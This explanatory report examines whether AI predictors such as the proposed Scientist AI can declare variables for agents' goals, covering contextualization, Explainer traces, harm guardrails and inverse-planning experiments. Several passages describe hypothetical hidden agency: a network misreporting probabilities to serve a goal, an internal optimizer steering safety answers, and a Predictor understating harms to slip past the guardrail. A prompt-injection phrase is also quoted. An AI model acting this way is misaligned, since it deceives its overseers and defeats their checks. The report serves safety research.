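# Named latent variables for the agents inside a world model

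## Why a predictor would need variables for agents

An agent variable is a labelled part of an AI system's model of the world that stands for someone or something with goals, such as a person, a company or another AI system. The idea comes from research on AI systems that forecast and explain but do not act. Such a system learns mostly from what people have written, and people write to sell, flatter and hide what they have done as well as to inform. To predict their writing well, it has to learn something about those motives. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think it plausible that a system trained to imitate human writing also comes to imitate human drives. One proposed remedy is to give every agent in the model a labelled variable, so that people can see where the goals are and keep them from influencing the answers. Whether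 this works depends largely on whether goals can also exist in unlabelled parts of the model.

### A small world model

A world model is a system's representation of how the world produces the data it receives. Suppose a town has banned garden watering, and a system has to work out why one neighbour's lawn is wet this morning. Using invented numbers, suppose it rains on one night in five, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the neighbour is willing to break the ban and lie about it, in which case she waters on every dry night. The lawn is wet if it rained or she watered.

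The system observes the lawn, but it has to infer last night's rain, which it did not observe, and the neighbour's willingness, which nobody can observe directly. Quantities that a system has to infer are called latent variables. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Here rain and willingness both have arrows to watering (she doesn't water when it rains), and rain and watering both have arrows to the lawn. Each variable also has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and an independent random term. Bengio and colleagues write the mechanism of a variable $v$ as $v = f_v(\mathrm{pa}_v, \eta_v)$, where $\mathrm{pa}_v$ is the set of direct causes and $\eta_v$ is the random term.

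The prior is the set of probabilities the system starts with, and the posterior is the set it has after taking the data into account. In a case this small, one can compute the posterior by crossing out every row that conflicts with the wet lawn and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

| Rain last night | Neighbour willing to water | Prior | Lawn | Posterior after seeing a wet lawn |
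|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | wet | 0.14 |
| yes | no | 0.14 | wet | 0.32 |
| no | yes | 0.24 | wet | 0.55 |
| no | no | 0.56 | dry | 0 |

The wet lawn raises the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.45 and the probability that the neighbour is willing to break the ban from 0.30 to 0.68. A dry street outside would then leave only the row with no rain and a willing neighbour.

A real system isn't given its causal graph, so it has to weigh many candidate causal models, or theories, against each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which each theory gets a posterior weight proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigned to the observed data. The system then averages the theories' predictions using these weights.

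### What the system loses without the agent

A simpler model could leave out the neighbour's willingness and treat watering as a chance event that happens on three dry nights in ten. Given only a wet lawn, both models put the probability of rain at 0.45. They differ when the neighbour calls over the fence that it rained last night. She would say this if it had rained, but also if she had watered and wanted to hide it, so the model with a variable for her willingness keeps the probability at 0.45. The simpler model, if it treats her remark as a report that is right nine times in ten, raises the probability to 0.88.

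The two models also make different forecasts. Once the dry street shows that she wet the lawn, the model with the variable predicts a wet lawn every morning, except after a night when an inspector is around. The probability then drops to 0.20, the chance of rain. The chance-event model gives a probability of 0.44 for every night, whether or not an inspector is around.

The main reason for putting goals and beliefs in a model is that they help predict what an agent will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calls beliefs, intentions and goals the most natural abstractions for this purpose, because someone who knows which goal a system behaves as if it had can make reasonable predictions about new situations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this way of predicting things the intentional stance. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example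 of a drone, which could deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on the goal. The agents can also be AIs. In the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had supplied, so a predictor that learns from records of that month has to account for AI agents as well as people.

A predictor of text needs these variables even more, because almost all text is something one person said to others. If a corpus contains the sentence X, the system has observed only that someone wrote X. Bengio and colleagues treat the truth of X as one possible cause of that event and the author's intentions as another. The intentions never appear in the data, so the system can at best infer how probable they are.

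The argument shows that a good predictor has to contain information about people's aims somewhere, but not that it needs a *declared* variable for them. Ordinary language models predict human text well without a variable set aside for the author's goal. Giving information about aims a name and a fixed place is a further choice, which designers would make for safety.

### Predicting an agent and being one

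In this report, an agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its pursuing goals given its beliefs. This is a matter of degree. A thermostat barely fits the definition, a chess program fits it better, and a person fits it better still. Later sections discuss formal criteria. Bengio and colleagues divide agency into the ability to affect the world, the knowledge and reasoning to do so well, and goal-directedness, which they describe as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else decides between them. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only fits the probabilities in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one class double weight.

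On this account, a model can contain agents without being one. The lawn model represents a liar, but its answer of 0.45 is not a lie. Bengio and colleagues base the 2026 paper on the same distinction, between honestly forecasting what agents will do and issuing forecasts to bring something about. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers some support for this view. It shows theoretically that an accurate world model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent. It does not show that a good world model must be an agent, and it describes passive question-answering systems as essentially world models.

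The distinction between predicting an agent and acting as one is hard to maintain. A language model that has learned only the distribution of human text has no goals of its own, as Bengio and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper, but a user can write a goal into its input, and the model then outputs what a person with that goal would presumably have written. If that output controls a keyboard or a bank account, the model's predictions of what the person would do next become actions that serve the person's goal, even though the model's training hasn't changed and it has no intentions of its own.

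### What an agent variable holds, and what it is for

An agent variable is a latent variable that designers declare in the world model to stand for an agent, or for its goal, belief or plan. A full agent variable might cover the agent's identity (for example, that this is the same neighbour who complained about the hedge in May), goal, beliefs, plan and actions. The system can usually observe some or all of the actions and must infer everything else. In the graph, beliefs depend on what the agent has seen, the plan depends on the goal and beliefs, and the actions depend on the plan. Working backwards from actions to goals and beliefs is called inverse planning, and psychologists have tested it on people.

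Goals and beliefs need separate variables because different combinations of them can produce the same action. A drone that hovers over the wrong house may be on a different errand, or it may be delivering a pizza using a mislabelled map. There is no settled account of what these variables should contain. According to *Math for AI safety*, mathematicians have yet to supply precise definitions of goal and belief that somebody could use to measure an AI system.

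Designers could use such variables for tagging and auditing. Tagging marks which parts of the model are agents. In the lawn model, the neighbour gets a tag but the rain does not. Auditing means reading off which goals the model attributes to the tagged parts and with what confidence, such as a probability of 0.68 that the neighbour will break the ban. An auditor can then check what evidence that figure is based on.

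Exclusion keeps the aims of tagged agents from selecting the system's answers, but the system can still use those aims as evidence about the world. The neighbour's motive to lie, for example, is the reason to give her remark no weight, so a system that ignored the motive would do worse. The system would violate exclusion if it answered "yes, it rained" because she wanted it to.

Auditing and exclusion both depend on tagging. An auditor who checks the tagged variables will miss a goal stored in an untagged one, and a rule that blocks the influence of tagged agents will not block that of untagged agents.

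### Where agency could remain undeclared

Undeclared agency is goal-directed behaviour produced by a component that is not declared as an agent variable. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, uses the related term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not be visible in a system's answers. Undeclared agency is slightly broader because it also covers an agent that exists in the world, and so belongs in the model, but is mislabelled. It could occur in three places.

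**A theory can represent an agent's behaviour in a mechanism typed as ordinary.** A mechanism, as defined above, can be any function from causes to effects. An agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, is such a function, so the mathematics allows a policy to be labelled "valve". Imagine a theory of the lawn that replaces the neighbour with a garden valve that opens on dry nights unless an inspector is due. This theory lists no agents, but it predicts the lawn as well as the original did.

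Bengio and colleagues consider a more worrying version, in which a theory both explains the data and encodes hidden goals. The 2026 paper argues that if an explanation built around a malicious agent came to dominate, someone could detect it by querying the system's explanations of the data. That seems right as long as the explanations describe the agent as an agent, which they might not do in the valve example.

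**An agent can be spread over several components, none of which is an agent alone.** A moisture sensor, a timer and a valve can together keep a lawn at a fixed dampness through any weather, even though each part is correctly labelled. Similarly, a firm can pursue a market for years through clerks who don't care about it. The nearest case in the literature on non-agentic predictors concerns the code around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the new observations into the next question. The loop pursues the goal, although the predictor only estimates probabilities and the program only passes messages. Applying this to variables inside a single theory is an extrapolation, but it is hard to see what would prevent them from combining in the same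 way.

**In the network that performs the inference.** The lawn example used a table of four rows. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the table, and with 300 variables it would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so a real system has to train a neural network to approximate the posterior. This network is separate from the world model and usually much harder to read. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code, while playing it well takes a large network.

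Even if the theory is correct and every agent in it has a tag, the network could still misreport a probability. If the posterior probability of rain is 0.45, it could output 0.88 on this question, where the error serves some goal, and the correct figure nearly everywhere else. Reading the tags would not reveal the fault, because the tags are right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer in the network's weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a network, a claim about probabilities that has to be judged separately from what the tags can do.

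### The state of the evidence

Building a complete system would be a good way to settle these questions. It would have a learned world model, declared variables for its agents and working versions of all three uses, but no such system seems to exist yet, at least in public. The closest design is probably the Scientist AI, the non-agentic predictor that the two papers by Bengio's group propose, and it is unfinished. The 2026 paper states requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no completed algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues also deliberately leave the system to discover causes such as the author's intentions, so the design doesn't reserve a variable for each speaker's goal. In September 2026, when Canada promised the project 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych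 AI* described LawZero as still working on the model.

The evidence therefore comes from partial designs and analogous systems: people who infer each other's goals, programs with hand-built agent variables, and networks whose parts are labeled for something other than agency. The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how close the analogy is and which of the three places it applies to.

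## How the Scientist AI design separates what is true from what agents say

The Scientist AI design would change the form of the training data to keep writers' aims out of the system's answers. A sentence from a brochure would enter the data as a record that somebody wrote it, rather than as a fact about the world, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it was true.

The documents use different names for the parts of the system. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a world model that proposes causal theories and an inference machine that answers questions. In their 2026 paper, they call the network that assigns probabilities the Predictor and add an Explainer, a model that proposes statements that might explain the data. *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, uses the words estimator and generator for roughly the same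 pair. These documents show what the designers propose, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments, so for now readers have to judge the design by working through what it would do.

### Records that stay true when the claim is false

The designers call the rewriting step contextualization. It turns the data into records of two kinds, factual observations and communication acts. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a statement with a proof. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the venue and the date. Most ordinary text is recorded as communication acts by default. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats even the claims of scientific papers this way. He called the procedure "truthification" at the time, because a record that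 someone made a false claim is still true.

The 2026 paper gives an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The Society did state this, so the record of the statement is true. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis in factual syntax, the form that the design also uses for measurements. The Predictor has to estimate how probable such a hypothesis is, because factual syntax doesn't assert that it is true. Here the estimate should be close to zero because the claim contradicts nearly everything else in the data.

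Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet filled with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat it. In contextualized data, each copy would mainly be further evidence about the people who write such things. This depends on the system finding a good explanation for the copies, though. A thousand independent reports of a flood in a town should make a flood there very probable, even though those records would have exactly the same syntax as the flat-Earth ones. Contextualization doesn't settle whether a repeated claim is true, and to judge that, the system needs some account of why people wrote what they wrote.

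Some sentences make no claim. "Hello!" becomes a record that Yoshua said hello. The 2026 paper treats "Red is the best color" in two ways, as a record that Yoshua said it and as a statement that Yoshua prefers red to other colours. The second treatment infers a preference from a remark, but he may have been agreeing with a child. If an automatic step rewrote billions of sentences this way, it would add guesses about people's minds to the data as if they were observations. The formal definition of a communication act seems to allow only the first treatment.

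Measurements are also hard to assign to one of the two kinds of record. Bengio and colleagues count observations from medical studies as factual data, but a dataset usually gets them from a report that somebody wrote. If a company publishes its three good trials and withholds its four bad ones, it has reported nothing false, but its motive has still shaped the factual data. The mathematics of the 2026 paper includes a variable for which statement was selected as each observation, so in principle the system can reason about what is missing. However, the argument requires that nobody has curated the data adversarially, and it leaves deliberate attacks of this kind out of its scope.

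Contextualization might also help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The model would receive the words "ignore previous instructions" as a record that a web page contained them, rather than as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection and leave the details to future work. An attacker who could corrupt the rewriting step would get around it.

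### A variable for every sentence

In the 2026 design, every valid statement $s$ in natural language, mathematics or code has a variable $v_s$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The sentence that names a variable has to supply its meaning, whereas variables in an ordinary statistical model usually get theirs from labelled examples. Bengio expects this to work for sentences the system has never encountered, because language models already generalize across language in this way. There are infinitely many variables, so nobody can write down the whole causal graph, and a causal model is a program that takes any variable and returns its direct causes and its mechanism.

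"The author wrote this to sell the drug" is therefore already a variable, as is "the author owns a dog". In this limited sense, the design has a variable for every goal that anyone could put into words. But it doesn't mark which variables concern agents or guarantee that a prediction about an agent's writing will use the relevant one.

Unlike in the lawn example, an auditor also has no complete graph to read. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the causal world model as implicit in the estimator until the generator draws out the part relevant to a question. The auditor would see a different fragment for each question and would have to infer the rest of the model from those fragments.

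### One drug and two kinds of author

As an invented example, suppose a drug of a certain type has a 30% chance of working. An author writing about it has an 80% chance of wanting to inform people and a 20% chance of wanting to sell the drug. An informer writes "it works" 90% of the time if the drug works and 10% of the time if it doesn't. A seller writes it 95% of the time either way.

| Drug works | Author's aim | Prior | Chance of writing "it works" | Product | Posterior after the text |
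|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | inform | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 | 0.47 |
| yes | sell | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.12 |
| no | inform | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.12 |
| no | sell | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.133 | 0.29 |

The products add up to 0.46, the probability that the author writes "it works". A system that only imitates text learns this number, which is the probability of a communication act. The factual claim that the drug works has a probability of 0.30 before the author writes anything. Once the author has written "it works", that probability rises to 0.59, and the probability that the author is a seller rises from 0.20 to 0.41.

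A model that has no variable for the author's aim and treats every author as an informer would put the probability that the drug works at 0.79. But a model could lack the variable and still have learned how often authors write "it works", which is 91 per cent of the time for drugs that do and 27 per cent for drugs that don't. That model would also arrive at 0.59, so for a single text by an unknown author, correct averages are as good as a variable for the aim.

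The difference appears when we know more about the author. Suppose she also writes that a second, unrelated drug works, and the prior for that drug was also 0.3. Sellers praise everything, so the probability that she is a seller rises to 0.66, and the probability that the first drug works falls to 0.47, or to 0.31 if she has praised five such drugs. The model that uses averages stays at 0.59 because it doesn't connect her texts to each other. This is a good reason to record the source of each communication act, as contextualization does, so that a system can at least learn that the five texts come from one person.

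### The rule about "x is true"

A system could predict contextualized text well and still be of little use, because it might learn how often people write "it works" in various circumstances without ever estimating whether anything works. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the truth of a claim $x$ among the statements it proposes as explanations whenever a communication act asserts $x$. For the author's text, those statements must include "the drug works."

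During training, the Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements, perhaps connected by a graph, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. The error signal then adjusts those probabilities along with the prediction of the text. The Predictor therefore has to estimate what is true about the drug whenever it trains on a text about it, even though no one has supplied the right answer. At run time, the Predictor can evaluate several sets of proposed statements, and the system averages the results.

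Bengio and colleagues explicitly make the plausible assumption that facts will usually be better explanations than habits of speech. They argue that facts allow shorter explanations. If the drug works, that one fact helps explain trial results, patients' letters, repeat orders and a rival's complaints to the regulator. Without it, a model needs a separate explanation for each, and the longer description gets a lower prior probability.

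The same reasoning also favours representing some agents. Suppose ten enthusiastic articles about the drug all come from authors with the same undisclosed sponsor. The sponsor is a single cause that would explain all ten articles, as the drug's success would be. A well-trained system should give weight to both explanations, since the argument does not favour facts about molecules over facts about sponsors. This gives the system a reason to include agents in the model, but that reason is economy of description rather than a rule, and the system might not describe the sponsor as somebody with a goal.

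### What an Explainer trace would show

The system can return its list of proposed statements together with its answer, as a trace that people can inspect. For the drug, a good trace would contain the statement "the author is selling" with a probability of 0.41. The Predictor would put the drug at 0.30 if she is and at 0.79 if she isn't. The answer then follows from the rule for averages:

$$0.41 \times 0.30 + 0.59 \times 0.79 = 0.59$$

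(It is a coincidence that the author's chance of being an informer and the drug's chance of working round to the same number.)

The design's training objective penalizes inconsistent traces. Suppose the trace gave only 0.05 for "the author is selling" and left the other figures alone. The average would then be 0.77, which is inconsistent with an answer of 0.59. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a rationale that merely looks plausible incurs a penalty somewhere. That seems right for a single altered number, but a trace with two altered numbers can be consistent. If the probability that the author is selling is 0.05 and the drug's chance of working given an informer is 0.61 instead of 0.79, the average is 0.59 again. Someone could catch this only with other evidence about how reliable informers are.

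For agent variables, it matters more that the trace can omit the author's aim entirely. The rule requires only "the drug works". A Predictor whose weights contain a lot about salesmanship could output 0.59 with a trace that mentions only the drug, without breaking any rule of the design. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations that involve an agent to appear in sampled traces whenever the system can put its knowledge into words. They also acknowledge that some internal representations might never appear this way, which is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

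Fornasiere and colleagues hope that the need to explain will create a bottleneck, so that predictions have to pass through a structure that people can read. In the 2026 design, though, the Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, and those answers bypass the bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct route to fast intuition and the route through the Explainer to slow reasoning.

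The designers also hold the Explainer to a lower standard than the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the Explainer may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the neutral Predictor will evaluate them. This would be harmless if the Predictor were perfectly coherent, since averaging over any set of statements would give the same answer. But a real Predictor will have gaps. If its quick answer about the drug is 0.79, and it would reach 0.59 only on considering that the author might be selling, then an Explainer that never raises that possibility leaves the error in place, much as a lawyer can mislead a jury by choosing which true facts to mention.

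### Too few facts to learn from

Outside mathematics and formal science, nearly all of the data would be communication acts. Bengio and colleagues warn that if the training data for a domain contains little factual syntax, the system may give poor answers when people use that syntax to ask about the domain. Bengio conceded in the talk that carefully labelling facts "is not going to give a lot of training data for the factual syntax".

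The Scientist AI design requires the Explainer to propose the truth of each claim as a latent statement of the form "x is true". The Predictor therefore gets practice in factual syntax wherever people make claims, even if no measurement exists. Real measurements, replicated experiments and proofs add direct training. The design also relies on language being compositional, so that a system that has learned to distinguish claims from facts in chemistry has some chance of doing the same in history. The authors describe these as premises that need testing in an actual system.

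The reply shows that factual statements would get a training signal, but it is less clear that the signal fixes what they mean. Training rewards the variable named "the drug works" for helping to predict the data, and the variable could help to predict enthusiastic articles even if it actually tracked whether the drug has a large advertising budget. The authors expect the wider pattern of evidence to rule out such a reading, because the variable also has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. For example, an advertising budget would predict trial results badly. When asked at the talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this problem. He has arguments that the meaning of latent variables shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested evaluations to check for it.

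The reply is fairly convincing for drugs, which can be tested in trials, but weaker for motives. No trial can test a statement like "the author is selling". The system has to fix its meaning from indirect evidence such as payments, retractions, court findings and what other people say about the author. Many of these are themselves communication acts by people with their own motives. So the factual statements that would serve as agent variables are among those with the least direct support in the data.

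### Keeping the author out of the answer

The simplest way to exclude an author's aims is to delete the author and everything she wrote. In the example, this returns the probability that the drug works to 0.30, its value before anyone said anything, so her wish to sell can no longer affect the answer. But four authors in five wanted to inform, and their texts were good evidence. Deletion therefore discards the whole rise from 0.30 to 0.59 to avoid a mistaken rise to 0.79.

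The Scientist AI design instead uses the form of the question to separate what is true from what agents say. A user who asks in factual syntax whether the drug works should get 0.59, which takes the author's possible motives into account without serving them. A user who asks what such an author would write gets a prediction of her behaviour. The same network has to answer both questions. Bengio and colleagues point out that one can recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking about statements of the form "the next word is ...", and they present this as a sign that contextualization loses no information. It also means that the network can still imitate authors, and that the design relies on the syntax of the question to keep imitation out of factual answers.

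Factual syntax isn't enough for this. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of asking what an expert chemist would "factually" do to synthesize LSD. The answer is a true statement about an agent and also a recipe. They suggest that a public version might only need to limit users to questions in "fact mode" and bar questions about the behaviour of agents, with a second copy of the system filtering out forbidden questions. Barring questions about agents would exclude many useful ones, from elections to insurance fraud. The filter would also have to recognize an agent, and a question about the garden valve in the earlier example would presumably pass.

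The designers treat the system's own answers as another source of influence that they have to control. In the drug example, the text is evidence because both the drug and the author's aim affect it. If a clerk writes "it works" because a coin came up heads, the words carry no information about the drug and the probability stays at 0.30. Statisticians write such an intervention as $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$: somebody sets the value of a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply this to published predictions. The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form

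$$Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q(a \mid b) = q)\big),$$

where $Q(y \mid x)$ is its probability for $y$ given $x$, and $\tilde Q(a \mid b) = q$ means that the system has released the number $q$ as its answer to some question about $a$ given $b$. Publishing 0.59 may change next month's sales, and the Predictor can say so. It can't change whether the molecule worked last year, so the released figure must not count as fresh evidence for itself. No training signal may flow back through it either, so the system never gets credit for the effects of its answers.

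Publishing a forecast can still change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the drug will sell out with probability 0.9 if the published forecast is at least 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Either 0.9 or 0.1 would be an accurate forecast once published, so a predictor that could choose between them could influence how much of the drug people buy. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold makes this choice instead. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the Predictor, and it has to follow explicit criteria that people have audited. If no forecast stays accurate after publication, the scaffold picks one that comes close.

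An earlier approach, in the 2025 paper, is to ask only about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it unread. Bengio and colleagues note that this can fail if the hypothetical contradicts what the system has learned. The hypothetical then has probability zero, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Any number would count as correct, so a preference somewhere in the network could determine the answer. They propose a guardrail that rejects questions with impossible or extremely improbable premises.

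The system in the 2025 paper also keeps no memory between questions, so identical questions get the same answer and no plan can build up across them. Bengio and colleagues note that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from clues in the question, and they advise leaving out references to the AI. This is harder when the system serves as its own guardrail in the 2026 design, because the question may include a history of earlier queries.

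### The guardrail

The guardrail is a last check before an answer leaves the system. Designers first describe a harmful event $H$ in plain language. The Predictor then estimates how much more likely $H$ becomes if the system releases its answer $q$ than if it stays silent:

$$\Delta = \Big[\operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = q)\big) - \operatorname{logit} Q\big(H \mid c, \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q = \text{no prediction})\big)\Big]_+$$

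Here $c$ is the context, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, and the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the answer. Suppose releasing the answer 0.59 would lead some patients to drop a treatment they need, raising the probability of serious harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.70, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system withholds the answer.

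Modelling agents honestly helps the guardrail. If the Predictor assigns substantial probability to a seller exploiting a favourable answer, the harm he might do raises $\Delta$ and makes the system more cautious. Bengio and colleagues added similar caution in 2025 for vague safety rules. The system would consider every plausible interpretation of a rule and estimate the probability that an output violates at least one of them.

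Bengio and colleagues are fairly open about the guardrail's limits. It works only if withholding an answer is safe, which is not the case when a doctor is waiting for one. Many answers that each fall just below the risk threshold could add up to a large risk, so the designers add a separate limit for the whole run of answers and say that somebody has to check or assume that the system meets it. The harm estimate also comes from the same kind of Predictor that the guardrail is meant to check. A network that understated harms in a coordinated way would get past the guardrail, so the design also relies on the argument that training is unlikely to produce such a network.

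The guardrail also has to protect against dangers that separating facts from claims doesn't prevent. Suppose someone asks which plan would cure cancer, and the best plan includes building an autonomous AI to run the laboratories. "This plan would cure cancer" is a factual statement and may well be true. An honest system with no goals would give it a high probability, and anyone who followed the plan would build an agent. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that requests for plans can bring back the dangers of goal-seeking even without reward during training, and they rely on hypothetical questions and guardrails to contain those dangers. Whether that works depends on the guardrail recognizing the dangerous step.

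### Learning causes without acting

The design depends on causal models, which are hard to learn from observation alone. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may cure them, or healthier people may be more willing to take it. No amount of such data can show which explanation is right without an experiment or some prior causal assumption. Agents can run experiments, but a predictor that never acts seems ill-equipped to learn what causes what, including whether an author's wish to sell caused her to write.

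Causal assumptions are easy to find. For example, causes don't come after their effects, and Bengio and colleagues build this into the models they allow. People also often describe causes, and they are often right. The training data would include the results of past experiments, and in the 2025 proposal the system would suggest new ones for people to carry out. In the 2026 paper, the scaffold handles any remaining activity, such as searching databases or running code. This seems enough for the system to learn about causes, though probably more slowly than one that can try things for itself. Some ambiguity would remain even with unlimited data. Bengio and colleagues mention that their models can't tell whether a weight in kilograms causes the weight in pounds or the other way round. That is harmless for weights, but the same ambiguity about a firm and its managers would leave it unclear whose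 goal it was.

### Where a declared agent variable would differ

The Scientist AI design requires one latent statement about each claim. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues leave the intentions of the claim's author for the system to discover, so no rule requires a trace to include them.

It is easier to require a variable for a statement's truth than for its writer's intention, because the text supplies the wording of the statement but not of the intention. If a brochure says "the drug works", the statement to evaluate is "the drug works", but the writer may want to sell the drug, impress a former colleague, or just finish the page. A designer could still require one standard question for every communication act, such as whether the source wrote it to achieve something other than informing the reader. In the drug example, this is the seller variable, and it would appear with its value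 of 0.41 in every trace about the text. This would be a modest addition to the existing rule, but neither paper makes it.

Even with this addition, the system would declare sources, not agents in general. The recorded source of a press release may be a junior employee with no view about the drug, while the marketing director whose goal shaped the text signed nothing. An agent that acts without writing, like the neighbour with her hose, leaves no communication acts. It would appear in the model only if the Explainer happened to describe it, and the design would not require the Explainer to describe it as an agent rather than as a valve.

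Contextualization also has no algorithm yet. For the short term, the 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing language model as a guardrail and teaching it to turn a passage of text into probabilities over sequences of logical statements, which would be a step in that direction. The full Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people, but the 2026 paper says a version built on one could provide useful evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, and give no results.

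Some of the tests that the 2026 paper suggests would be easy to run on a prototype. One is to ask about the same claim in both syntaxes and check that the answers differ where people have a reason to lie. Another is to check that the answers stay the same when the claim is paraphrased or translated. Researchers could extend these tests to agent variables by writing a synthetic corpus in which a hidden sponsor pays for some of the articles, training the system on it, and counting how often a sponsor appears in the traces when nobody has told the Explainer to look for one.

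## Experiments with people: inferring goals and beliefs from actions

People constantly judge each other's motives, mostly from what others do, even though nobody can run an experiment to find out, for example, whether an author wrote a text to sell something. Psychologists have a fairly precise account of how people might do this, called inverse planning. In this account, an observer infers someone's goal from their actions by applying Bayes' rule to a rough model of how a person with a given goal would plan. When the observer also infers what the person has seen and believes, psychologists usually call this a Bayesian theory of mind.

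Researchers declared the agent variables in the computer models in these experiments by hand, at first only for the goal and later for beliefs too. The experiments test whether the values of those variables match people's judgements about the same behaviour.

### A walker in a corridor

Suppose a woman in the middle of a corridor is walking to either door A at one end or door B at the other. To infer her goal from her steps, an observer needs a forward model, which gives the probability of each action for each possible goal. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world (here, the woman's position), the actions she can take, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the cost of each action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step in the corridor has a cost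 of 1, and the costs stop when she reaches her door.

The value $V_g(s)$ of a state $s$ is minus the cost she can expect to pay on the way from there to her goal $g$. The value of an action $a$ is then the value of wherever it leads, minus its own cost $C(a)$:

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_g(s') - C(a)$$

If she wants door A and it is five steps away, a step towards it has a value of −5, one for the step and four for the rest of the walk. A step the other way has a value of −7. A perfect planner would always step towards A. Real people dawdle and get distracted, so Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, use a softer rule:

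$$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q_g(s,a'))}$$

This is the noisy-rational choice rule. At $\beta = 0$ the walker moves at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always takes the best step. With $\beta = 1$ and two possible actions, a walker heading for A steps towards it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$, and a walker heading for B takes the same step with probability 0.12.

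The observer can now turn the model round. The posterior probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of every action he has seen:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

If both doors were equally likely at the start, two steps towards A give odds of $(0.88/0.12)^2$, or about 55 to 1, in favour of A. That is a probability of 0.98. The answer depends heavily on $\beta$:

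| β | Chance of a step towards her own goal | Odds for A after two steps towards A | Odds for A after one more step, towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 55 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 3,000 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

Two steps aren't enough to determine which row is right, so an auditor who reads 0.98 off a goal variable is also relying on someone's estimate of how erratic the agent is.

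These figures assume that the walker plans as if she will make no more mistakes. In the 2005 model, Baker and colleagues include later mistakes in the expected cost, so each step in the wrong direction adds more to it. In a long corridor this would raise 0.88 to about 0.92 and the odds after two steps to about 120 to 1.

To get the probabilities for the formula, the observer has to plan a route to A and a route to B, so an inverse planner contains a working planner. This planner isn't an agent, since it takes any goal as input and returns probabilities. But a short program that always gave it the same goal and carried out the most likely action would be an agent. A declared goal variable makes it easier to see which goal the planner is working on at any moment, but it doesn't remove the planner.

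### Moving circles in a maze

Infants seem to take account of obstacles in an agent's way. In experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues that the 2005 paper describes, infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters moved the obstacle aside, the infants looked longer when the circle still took the curved path than when it went straight, which psychologists read as a sign of surprise. Infants who had seen the same jump with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths. Inverse planning gives a similar pattern because a curved path is efficient only when something blocks the straight one, and an inefficient path suggests some further goal.

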